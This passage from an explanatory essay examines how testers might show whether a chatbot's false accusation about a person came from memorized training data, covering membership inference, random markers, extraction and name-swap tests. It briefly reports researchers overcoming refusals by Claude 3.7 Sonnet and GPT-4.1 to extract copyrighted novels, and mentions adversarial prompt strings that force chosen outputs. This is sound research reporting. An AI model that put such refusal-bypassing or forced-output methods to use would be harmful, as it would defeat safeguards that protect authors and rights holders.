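Testers therefore rely on controls, which are other texts that were certainly not in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues give an extreme example of how controls can mislead, and it fits the Vörnhagen post well. Suppose half of all models trained without the post would still score it highly, through some accident of training, while no other absent text ever scores highly. Thousands of controls would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, but the true rate for this post would be 50 percent.

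Suitable absent texts are also hard to find. Texts written after the model's cutoff date differ in subject and style from earlier ones. Texts from the weeks just before and after the cutoff are more alike, but they help only if the disputed text also dates from those weeks. The official date may also be wrong, because the developer may have last visited a particular website a year earlier or added newer material later.

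An author could instead compare a published work with drafts she never shared. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that publication changes what other people write. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter, but not on the novels, would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Leo Osborne version. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the novels.

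This last objection matters less when the test is used to find out whether a claim, rather than a particular document, was in the training data. If the model never trained on the post about Vörnhagen but did train on ten replies repeating its accusation, a test that flags the post wrongly suggests that the model saw the post, but correctly suggests that it saw the accusation being made. If the replies rejected the accusation, both conclusions are wrong.

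Some of the objections do not apply to open models. With OLMo 2, researchers can check which texts were absent from the training data and train comparison models, as Banaei and colleagues did. But they can also search the corpus, so membership inference adds little except where the search might have missed something.

### Could a planted marker help?

Zhang, Das and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence with a defensible false-positive rate: random markers, watermarks and extraction. A random marker works as follows. Before publishing an article, a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to it. Later it asks how probable the model finds that number, compared with other numbers that it could have drawn. If the model did not train on the article or a copy, the real number has no reason to rank above the others. The tester can therefore calculate the false-positive rate without knowing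 anything about the training data:

false-positive rate ≤ k / number of possible markers

Here, k is the lowest rank that the tester accepts as proof. If the real number must be among the 10 most probable of 1,000 candidates, the rate is at most 1 percent. The calculation holds only if the publisher chose the marker at random before training and the marker influenced nothing else that the model trained on.

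Someone who learns of an accusation from a chatbot is too late to add a marker to the source, which a stranger probably wrote. The model has already finished training, so a marker added now would reveal nothing about the version that produced the accusation. The person could put a marker in a published denial, which might later show that a newer model had trained on the denial. That could help prove that the developer had the correction in its data, but it wouldn't show where the original accusation came from.

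A marker could help afterwards only if somebody else had already planted it. A newspaper, court database or forum could add a random number to every page as a routine precaution, and Vörnhagen could then ask the operator to run the test on the page that accuses her. Some sites already give each page a random identifier for technical reasons. This might work as a marker if it was truly random, appeared in the text that the developer collected and was not used to choose or sort pages. The test would still need a model that returns log-probabilities or allows enough sampling to estimate them. A negative result would be only weak evidence that the page was not in the training data, because a model may train on a page once without retaining a nine-digit number.

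Watermarks spread the random signal over a whole text. The publisher secretly divides the vocabulary into favoured and disfavoured words and uses the favoured ones slightly more often. Researchers have detected watermarks in models when as little as 5 percent of the training text carried them, but a single accusation makes up a far smaller share of a corpus. Like a marker, a watermark must be added before publication. Extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the text, is the only one of these methods that requires no such preparation.

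### How a company could challenge the test in court

Two older studies of image classifiers show how a company could challenge a positive result even if the test performed as claimed. Neither study tested large language models, so their arguments are more applicable to those models than their numerical results are.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a trial in which an auditor gives a judge a list of examples that a company allegedly trained on, along with evidence that the membership inference test has a low false-positive rate. The company responds with new examples that closely resemble those on the list but were certainly not in its training data, and the test flags many of these as training data too. In the experiments, the false-positive rate on such lookalikes was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole data set.

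They compare this with forensic science. DNA experts calculate the probability of a chance match for the relevant population, because genetic variants are more common in some groups than in others. In tests of firearms examiners, the false-positive rate was 0.02 percent when the right gun was always among the options, and 1.5 percent in a study where it could be missing. A company accused over the Vörnhagen post could write a hundred similar posts about other bookkeepers and count how many the test flags. A careful investigator would do this before going to court, using posts of the same length and style, with equally rare names.

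*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a different defence for the company. A model learns in small steps, each based on a batch of training examples, and a developer can log the batches and the resulting weights. For every batch that contained the disputed example, the researchers looked for a batch without it that would have changed the weights almost identically. They put these substitutes into the log, which then described a way to train nearly the same model without the example.

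This worked for at least 98.8 percent of examples in a collection of handwritten digits and 87.8 percent in one of small photographs. It failed for unusual examples, which have no substitute with a similar effect. A bizarre accusation against a person with a rare name might be such an example, but a routine report of a fraud trial probably would not.

The altered log is a weaker defence against an accusation of memorization than it looks, because it proves only that the model could have been produced without the text. A developer that can produce an altered log must also have the real one, and the other side will ask for it. Ertan and colleagues note that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright case, relied on documents and the company's own admissions and did not consider any technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

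### Evidence from groups of documents

Groups of documents give much firmer evidence than single ones, because the quirks of individual documents average out. In the KTH experiment, training had an effect of 0.0221 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309 between pairs. Averaging 13 pairs shrinks the standard deviation to 0.0309 / √13, or about 0.0086, so the effect is more than two and a half times the noise. With 13 matched pairs, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate detected training about 80 percent of the time. When the researchers compared the average scores of 20 members and 20 non-members, the AUC was 0.990.

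This answers part of the criticism by Rezaei and Liu, since the matched partners are exactly the lookalikes that a company would produce. The test still needs good comparison texts. When Banaei and colleagues compared posts from Stack Exchange with 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. A larger group of papers would only have made the wrong result more certain. The reference model also matters, since the test needed 87 pairs instead of 13 when it used the public version from before mid-training.

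A person accused by a chatbot seldom has 13 documents that make the same accusation. But a group test can show whether the developer trained on the website where the accusation appeared. Suppose the test provides convincing evidence that the training data included most of a forum's archive, and this raises the estimated probability that the data included the post about Vörnhagen from 10 to 60 percent. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 8.8 would then raise that probability to 93 percent. Starting from 10 percent, the same flag would raise it to only 49 percent.

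An investigator who combines the two tests this way has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the model trained on the rest of the forum, the disputed post will score higher simply because it resembles the other posts, as unseen papers did in the KTH experiment. The likelihood ratio of 8.8 then holds only if the controls are posts from the same forum that the developer did not collect, and an outsider has few ways to identify those posts.

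## Does making the model repeat the text prove memorization?

Membership inference measures the probability a model assigns to a text supplied by the tester. Extraction is a stricter test because the model has to produce the text itself. If it reproduces a long and distinctive passage, memorization is the only plausible explanation, even when outsiders cannot search the training corpus. But accusations are rarely long or distinctive, and researchers cannot extract most of a model's training text.

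### From one continuation to a probability

The standard test starts with 100 tokens of known training text. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (about 37 English words), has it continue by always choosing the most probable next token, and checks whether its next 50 tokens match the rest of the text exactly.

This test misses a lot of memorized text, because it checks only one continuation and fails if a single comma differs. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, using Llama 1 13B, an older Meta model. The continuation made of the most probable tokens differed slightly from the novel, so the passage failed the test. But chatbots usually pick each token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. With that method, the exact text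 had a probability of 0.1431, so the model would reproduce it about once in seven attempts. Probabilistic extraction calculates this probability by multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens, so it requires no sampling.

Near-verbatim extraction also counts continuations that differ from the original by a few tokens. Two other versions of the *Gatsby* passage were close enough to count, and their probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671 raise the total probability to at least 0.3579. There are too many possible near-copies to score them all, so the researchers search for the most probable ones and treat the sum of their probabilities as a minimum. Among Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B had trained on, 1.42 percent passed the exact version of the probabilistic test and 2.57 percent passed the near-verbatim version.

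This tolerance makes sense in copyright cases, where a nearly identical copy can still infringe, but it is dangerous with accusations. Changing "acquitted" to "convicted", or one defendant's name to another's, alters only a few tokens. A near-verbatim test of an accusation should therefore require an exact match for the name, the offence and the outcome.

### Why a long match is convincing

A match is convincing evidence of memorization if the text is both long and hard to predict. Suppose a fluent model that has never seen a passage gives each token in it a probability of 0.3. It would produce the next 10 tokens correctly about once in 170,000 attempts, and the next 50 with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. In a stock phrase, each token might have a probability of 0.9, and the model would get 10 tokens right 35 percent of the time and 50 tokens right 0.5 percent of the time.

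A model can memorize only what it trained on, so a convincing match also shows that the passage, or a near-copy, was in the training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, used this reasoning on four commercial models whose training data is secret. In August and September 2025, they gave each model the opening sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. They supplied nothing else from the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while the researchers had to overcome refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. For the first Harry Potter novel, their most successful runs recovered:

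| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to recover. The researchers tried 13 older books, most of which they chose because another model had memorized them heavily. Most attempts on the 11 books still in copyright recovered no more than 10 percent of the text.

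Ahmed and colleagues joined matching runs of words separated by small differences, then counted only passages with at least 100 matching words. This may miss some memorized text, but a match that long could hardly be a coincidence. They also tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models continued even its opening. This single control adds modest support for memorization, but the length of the recovered passages is much stronger evidence.

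Few texts about private people circulate as widely as Harry Potter. These results show that extraction can work without access to the corpus, but not that it would work on a single forum post.

### A comparison with text the model never saw

A tester needs a way to decide what counts as memorization for texts longer than a three-word phrase but shorter than a 9,000-word passage. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose running the same extraction test on comparable texts that were not in the training data. The model cannot have memorized those texts, so its success on them shows how much it can get right by prediction alone.

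Suppose a tester finds a newspaper article accusing Ilse Vörnhagen, the fictional bookkeeper, and has 199 similar articles as matched controls. The tester gives the model the start of each article and calculates the probability of the exact words that follow. The result is a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

N is the number of controls. If three of the 199 score at least as high as the Vörnhagen article, p is 4/200, or 0.02.

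The formula is based on ranks. If the model did not train on the Vörnhagen article either, and the article is otherwise like the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it has a 4 in 200 chance of ranking in the top four. This is true however the scores are distributed and however the model works.

A tester chooses the acceptable false-positive rate in advance and claims memorization only if p is at or below that rate. The article in the example would pass at 5 percent but not at 1 percent. The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 199 controls, p cannot fall below 1/200, or 0.5 percent, so a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent requires more controls, at least 999.

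As with membership inference, a p-value of 0.02 does not mean a 98 percent probability that the article was in the training data.

The guarantee depends on how well the controls match the text under test. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used controls written after the model's training data ended, and they acknowledge that if these are harder to predict than the text under test, the real false-positive rate will be higher than stated. A small mismatch could change the result for a short phrase, but it could hardly explain a passage that scores many orders of magnitude above every control.

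The test can also undercount memorized passages. New articles often quote old ones, so a supposed control may contain text the model trained on. The researchers found 12 such controls among 5,000 Wikipedia passages. Removing them raised the share of training passages the researchers could call memorized, after subtracting false positives, from 0.44 to 3.06 percent at the strictest threshold they could set.

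### Short endings and long ones

For their main experiment, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that OLMo 2 32B had trained on and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the original. They also varied the length of the ending. The likelihood ratios in the last column follow from their figures:

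| Length of the ending | Reproduced, training passages | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% | 1.1 |
| 3 tokens | about 32% | about 22% | 1.5 |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 4.1 |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 18 |

At 10 tokens, the false-positive rate is about 24 percent of the extraction rate for training passages, so the model would have produced about a quarter of the apparent extractions without memorizing anything. The comparison cannot show which ones. An expert who tested only training passages would have attributed all the apparent extractions to memorization.

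At 50 tokens, the only false positive was a control that turned out to contain older text. The model reproduced none of the genuine controls, so the real likelihood ratio may be much higher than 18.

Scoring the probability of each ending, instead of checking one continuation, shows the same contrast between short and long endings. To keep false positives to 0.1 percent, the researchers counted a 10-token ending as memorized only if the model gave it a probability above 0.95. For a 50-token ending, a probability of about 1 in 112,000 was enough, because almost no control endings reached even that.

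For whole books, the thresholds are lower still. The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data, each paired with a newer book by the same author. They set the threshold just above the highest score of any 50-token passage in the newer book, after removing its quotations of older works, such as the repeated lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*. Unlike the Wikipedia test, this method has no calculated false-positive rate, because it compares one book with one other book. But most of the memorized text scored at least 100,000 times higher than the threshold.

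A passage can therefore be memorized even though no user will ever see it. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with controls and the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With 100,000 attempts, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* met this definition.

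The very low probabilities can still help someone find out where an accusation came from, because they can show that the model memorized an article even if the chatbot never repeats it word for word. But calculating them requires access to log-probabilities.

### What this means for an accusation

"Ilse Vörnhagen was convicted of fraud" has only about four tokens after the name. If the results for the Wikipedia passages also hold for accusations, a model is less than twice as likely to reproduce an ending that short if it has memorized the text than if it hasn't. Such a match would raise a 10 percent probability of memorization to about 14 percent, while a match of 50 tokens would raise it to at least 67 percent.

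If a prompt says that a Bremen court convicted the bookkeeper Ilse Vörnhagen of something, "embezzlement" is a natural next word for any bookkeeper. A tester can check this by putting 199 other rare names into the same prompt. If 120 of them make "embezzlement" at least as probable as her name does, the p-value, counting her own name, is 121/200, or about 0.6, and the completion is no evidence that the model memorized anything about her.

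Even a very low p-value in this test would show only that the model connects her name with the crime more strongly than it connects other names. Martin Bernklau's name might well pass the same test for fraud, because he reported on fraud trials for decades. The test can therefore produce the same result for a memorized accusation and a recombined one.

A long passage repeated from an article is much better evidence. Suppose a local newspaper reported the amount missing from the charity, the biscuit tin where police found the cash, and an odd remark by the judge. If the model is given only the first sentence and reproduces the next 40 words exactly, including those details, it memorized the article or a copy of it. The passage should include the accusation, because 40 words about the charity's history would show only that the model had memorized some text about the charity.

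Unlike membership inference, extraction can sometimes lead an investigator to a document that nobody knew about. If a chatbot's answer contains a long, unusual run of words, searching for those words may turn up the page they came from. To be the source, the page must predate the end of the model's training.

Most research on extraction is about copyright, where the wording itself matters. The law article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) discusses a German judgment that treated song lyrics reproduced by ChatGPT as copies contained in the model. An accusation does the same damage in any words, so extraction is a better test for copied lyrics than for a rumour.

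### Prompts that supply the answer

If the prompt contains the accusation, getting the model to repeat it doesn't prove the model memorized it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues showed this by asking a chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages that it had trained on and 3,000 that it had not. It repeated word for word 70.1 percent of the passages it had trained on and 70.6 percent of the others. Asking a chatbot to confirm that Vörnhagen stole from a charity has the same flaw, because the question already contains the accusation.

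A prompt can also leak the text without quoting it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported recovering up to 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books. It gave models detailed summaries of short excerpts, asked 100 times per excerpt for a full version in the author's style, and counted every match of five or more words. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that a summary already supplies the names, the events and their order, so a good writer could produce many five-word matches without having memorized the book. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that the model had memorized 20 to 51 percent of the book, although no answer matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

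Cooper has a stake in this dispute, since he helped develop competing measures. He accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to about 460 words, as genuine extraction. But the same procedure was not also run on books published after the models were trained, so nobody can tell how much of the 85 to 90 percent is coincidence. He went public because people preparing copyright lawsuits had asked him about using the paper as evidence.

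Leading prompts can be even harder to recognize. Some researchers have a computer search for any string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and count the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. Using a slightly relaxed version of this method, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce both a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made at the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The string for Brunson's remark looked like gibberish but contained several words from it.

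An expert who tries enough prompts could probably get a model to accuse almost anyone. A fair test uses a prompt that mentions no crime, such as the person's name or the neutral opening of an article. The tester should also record every prompt, including those that failed, and run the same prompts with other people's names. Such a record would make it much easier to judge Google's complaint about manipulative prompts in the *Starbuck* case.

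### Text the model never saw word for word

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) challenge the inference that a model must have been trained on a text it can reproduce. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found about 150,000 training passages, each 50 tokens long, whose second half it could reproduce exactly when given the first. They then deleted those passages from the data and trained again from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40 percent of the deleted passages when they had removed only exact copies, but only about 1 percent when they had also removed any text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage.

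The researchers checked a random sample of the passages that the new model could still complete, and found near-duplicates of every one in the original training data. The few passages that could still be completed after the strictest deletion were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had composed a distinctive passage by itself. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment with a small OLMo 2 model. Many of the texts that model had memorized were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different copies.

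Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also showed that a developer could cause such matches on purpose. They took recent texts that their models could not have seen, made as many as 2,000 damaged versions of each by replacing tokens at random or changing capital letters, and trained the models on those versions. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then reproduce one original exactly, although half the tokens in every damaged version of it were random. Searching the training data for a long exact phrase from that text would have found nothing.

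Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that these results are no argument against extraction. They count near-duplicates as training data because a model trained on one has seen the content, so they consider completing the passage to be memorization. The two groups largely agree about what the models did, but disagree about whether a text was "in" the training data if only a slightly different version was there.

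This reply is convincing for accusations unless the copies differ in the name or the verdict. Court reports often follow a template, and a model trained on fifty of them could complete another about someone else. A tester who extracts an accusation should therefore look for near-copies with other names before concluding that the accusation against this person appeared in any text.

### When the model does not repeat the text

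Failure to extract an accusation does not show that the model invented it. In the Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 2 32B reproduced fewer than 1 percent of the 50-token endings, although it had trained on all of them. If an investigator thinks an accusation has a 10 percent chance of being memorized, a failed test of this kind lowers that estimate only to 9.9 percent. The conformal test reflects this because its only possible results are a claim of memorization and no claim.

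A model can also fail to reproduce a book it was trained on. *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, was in Llama 3.1's training data, but only one of its passages scored above the threshold. In the tests of commercial models, all four failed to continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in a book collection often used for training. They had also failed on the novel published after their training ended, so the test did not distinguish a book that could have been in the data from one that could not.

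Refusals can also make the test miss memorized text. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter of Harry Potter, but Ahmed and colleagues note that it may have memorized more. If a chatbot declines to discuss crimes by private people, the test could miss a memorized accusation in the same way.

The most important limitation of extraction is that it only counts text that matches the source's wording. Given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the right characters and much of the right action, but in different words, and the researchers correctly counted none of it as extraction. A model that had learned an accusation against Vörnhagen from several differently worded posts would also score zero. Only a test that accepts the claim in any wording could detect that the model had learned it.

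## Do steady answers or internal signals separate recall from guessing?

Unlike extraction, several tests work on a claim in any wording. They measure how strongly the model links a name to an allegation, how consistently it repeats an answer, or its internal states as it answers. They detect inconsistent guesses fairly well, but are much worse at detecting false claims that the model repeats as consistently as facts.

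### Ranking a fact against its alternatives

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces WikiMem, a set of more than 5,000 sentence templates for testing what a model associates with a person. The templates cover 243 properties from the public database Wikidata, including occupation, spouse and "convicted of". To test whether a model links Jane Doe with biology, a program puts "biologist" and 100 alternatives, such as "nurse" and "carpenter", into a sentence about her profession and ranks them.

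The ranking uses surprise, which is the log-probability with its sign reversed. Some occupations are probable for anyone, and some names hint at particular answers, so Staufer corrects for both:

score = (surprise with "this person" − surprise with the real name) − average of (surprise with "this person" − surprise with a similar name)

The similar names are scrambled versions such as "Enaj Doe". Staufer gives the second correction full weight, which makes the terms for "this person" cancel out:

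score = average surprise with similar names − surprise with the real name

An occupation therefore ranks high if the real name makes it more probable than the scrambled names do. This correction is incomplete because scrambling "Jane" into "Enaj" also removes the suggestion that the person is a woman. Whatever a model infers from an ordinary first name can thus remain after the subtraction.

Staufer tested 15 open models on 200 people, half with a large web presence and half with a small one, using eleven phrasings of each fact. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B ranked a true answer first in 38.8 percent of phrasings for the well-known people and 22.4 percent for the lesser-known. Two larger models did worse on the lesser-known people, with the 70B version of Llama at 18.7 percent and Mistral Small 24B at 6.9 percent. If one successful phrasing per fact is enough, Llama 3.1 8B's rate for well-known people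 rises above 80 percent.

Staufer tested ordinary facts about occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship, but not criminal convictions. All 200 people in the test had Wikidata entries, which most private people lack.

Convictions also pose a problem for this method because every candidate sentence states that the person was convicted of something, so one crime has to rank first even for somebody with a clean record. If "embezzlement" ranks first for Ilse Vörnhagen, the fictional bookkeeper, the tester learns which crime goes best with her name, but not whether the model links her with crime at all.

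### Private people and commercial models

Chat services generally do not return the probability of a sentence supplied by the tester. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, therefore had models complete sentences whose last word was cut to two letters, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho". Their tool sends the first two letters of the true answer and 20 random pairs, each in five phrasings. Its confidence score is high when the completions converge on one answer.

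Across eight models, including GPT-5 and Grok-3, confidence was higher for 100 famous people than for 100 names that belonged to nobody. But confidence was sometimes high even when a model had no information about the person. Many models kept giving "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number.

The researchers also let 303 residents of the European Union test GPT-4o on their own names. About 45 percent of its top guesses were correct. It did well on gender (94 percent) and eye colour (over 70 percent), but got only 2 of 44 dates of birth right. Three people asked about their criminal convictions, too few to draw conclusions from. Eight asked how many people they had killed, and GPT-4o was right for seven of them, presumably by answering zero.

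Answers were correct 61 percent of the time for details that participants had seen or put online, and 32 percent of the time for other details. This gap could be a sign of memorization, but easy guesses may explain part of it. Gender was the most commonly chosen detail, most participants had it online, and it can usually be guessed from a first name.

Staufer and Morehouse argue that simple guessing can't easily explain why GPT-4o also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. But the tool sent the model the first two letters of the right answer, which could also explain the result. A prompt ending in "bl" makes "blue" an easy completion. A test for an accusation would have the same flaw if the tester supplied "em" for embezzlement.

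Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that a model may produce a personal detail from a memorized record, an inference from context, a combination of indirect clues or a guess from population averages, and that these sources are "indistinguishable from the output alone". They recommend gathering other evidence, for example by asking people whether they ever published the detail.

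### Swapping the name

A name-swap test avoids the problem of the top-ranked crime by keeping the allegation fixed and changing the person, as in the earlier check on the word "embezzlement". The tester puts Vörnhagen's name and 99 others, one at a time, in front of the words "was convicted of embezzling from a children's charity". For each name, the tester adds up the log-probabilities of only the words that follow it, because a rare name is improbable in any sentence.

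The other names should match hers in apparent gender, origin, generation and rarity. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) describes names as both social signals and "model-specific lexical objects". A model may process one surname as a single token and split another into several, so the names should also have similar token counts.

Researchers have long tested for discrimination by swapping names, at first on identical résumés sent to employers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews similar work on language models. Several studies found that names associated with a race or sex changed a model's advice. But in one replication, none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction, and asking for a rating instead of a ranking had about as much effect as changing the names. A tester should therefore set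 the wording and scoring before seeing any results.

Suppose the test produces these figures for Vörnhagen:

| Words after the name | Log-probability with her name | Average with the 99 others | Her rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| was convicted of embezzling from a children's charity | −18 | −24 | 1 |
| was acquitted of embezzling from a children's charity | −21 | −26 | 2 |
| audited the accounts of a children's charity | −17 | −22 | 1 |
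| was convicted of arson | −14 | −14 | 48 |

The evidence in the first row looks strong. Her name makes the accusation about 400 times as probable as a typical comparison name does, and an unremarkable name would rank first once in 100 tests (a conformal p-value of 0.01). The arson row shows that the model does not link her with every kind of crime.

The two middle rows undermine that conclusion. Her name also raises the probability the model assigns to the statements that she was acquitted and that she audited the charity's books. The model links her name to money at a children's charity, and it could have learned this from a report of her conviction, her acquittal or her work as an auditor.

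If only the first row stood out, the evidence for memorization would be stronger but still inconclusive. The model might have attached her name to another bookkeeper's conviction, or memorized the falsehood when it was trained on its own output in post-training.

The way the tester found the allegation also biases the test. The model generated it in an answer about Vörnhagen, so it will tend to fit her name better than other names even if the model made it up. A fairer control would repeat the whole process with fictional people. The tester would ask the model who each of them is, keep any accusations it invents, and run the name-swap test on those. If the fictional person ranks first for 30 of 100 such accusations, the false-positive rate is 30 percent instead of 1 percent.

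A developer could run a stronger test by comparing two versions of the model, only one of which had been trained on the disputed text. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with names and email addresses, applying the same small set of fine-tuning changes to both versions. The share of addresses that the previously trained version could produce rose from 42 to 63 percent, while the other version showed no gain. This comparison isolates the effect of earlier exposure, which no list of comparison names can do, but it requires a matching version that was never trained on the text.

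### Asking the same question again

A model with nothing to recall often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. Semantic entropy turns this into a measurement. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The tester asks the same question several times, and a second model groups the answers, putting two in the same group only if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, then:

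semantic entropy = −sum over groups of p × ln p

Suppose eight of ten answers about Vörnhagen describe an embezzler, one a painter and one a nurse. The entropy is 0.64. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.3 if all ten differed. The measure ignores differences in wording, so "She stole from a charity" and "she embezzled a charity's funds" belong in the same group.

The tester should ask each question in a fresh chat, with memory and web search off and the model version unchanged. Otherwise an earlier answer or a web page could make the model look consistent. The tester should also rephrase the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur in every phrasing. An accusation that appears with only one wording may depend more on that wording than on anything the model has stored about the person.

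Semantic entropy works fairly well on short questions. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama 3.3 70B in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Its AUC for separating right from wrong was 0.81 on answers to trivia questions, 0.71 on details in long factual answers, and 0.60 on details in long medical answers. An answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" is more like the long answers than the trivia answers.

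All these figures measure how well the test detects errors. A memorized falsehood is also an error, but a model may repeat it as steadily as a true fact. Scattered answers are therefore good evidence that a model is guessing, but a steady answer only weakly suggests that it memorized the claim. noyb said other accounts could reproduce the false answer about Holmen, but even if they could, that would not show that any document accused him.

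### Signals inside the model

A tester who has a model's weights can look at its hidden states, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Some patterns in these numbers mark a name as known or unknown. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one from Anthropic, that found such patterns affect whether a model answers a question or declines.

According to Anthropic's 2025 account of its Claude 3.5 Haiku model, the model declines to answer by default, and recognizing a name suppresses that default. When the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact the user wants, recognition can still suppress "I don't know", and the model fills the gap with a plausible guess. Bernklau's name could have had this effect, though nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could check. A "known name" signal therefore does not show a tester that the model has memorized the particular claim.

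Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 questions built from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person or thing named in the question and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as relying on a learned association. They give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together.

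They then tested how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The AUCs for Llama were:

| Signal | Errors without a strong association | Errors from a strong association |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the answer back to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state just before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
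| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The signals detected guesses well unless a strong association had led the model to a wrong answer. For those errors, probability and page views did no better than chance, and even the best internal signal was unreliable. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is drawing on what it has learned, not whether its answer is true. Consistency checks were also unreliable for errors caused by strong associations.

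That finding is more encouraging for identifying where a claim came from than for judging whether it is true. Among the least-viewed subjects, 94 percent of all answers were errors without a strong association and 1 percent were errors with one. Among the most-viewed, the figures were 34 and 14 percent. If the same pattern holds for accusations, an invention about someone like Holmen should usually produce internal signals that resemble guessing. False claims about Bernklau or Hood are more likely to resemble recall, since real articles connect their names with the crimes. But the experiment included no false claims known to be memorized from documents, so it did not test whether the signals separate memorized falsehoods from invented ones, which is the distinction a court would need.

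Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and other details. A probe is a small classifier that reads a hidden state h and calculates a probability:

probability of invention = σ(w · h + b)

Here, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each detail in thousands of long answers and label it as supported or not. For long factual answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUC of 0.87. A version that also adjusted the model's weights reached 0.90, and at a 10 percent false-positive rate it caught 72 percent of the unsupported details.

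That would give a flag a likelihood ratio of about 7 for a detail being unsupported, but not necessarily invented, because the labels counted details with "insufficient information" as hallucinated. A claim that a model memorized from a deleted forum post would have received the same label as an invented one. The labels also contained mistakes. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 80.6 percent of them and wrongly marked 15.8 percent of the unchanged details as errors.

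These probes also tend to be a poor fit for false accusations. Obeso and colleagues designed them to detect made-up details and acknowledge that many errors instead assert a false relationship between real things, as the false claim about Hood did.

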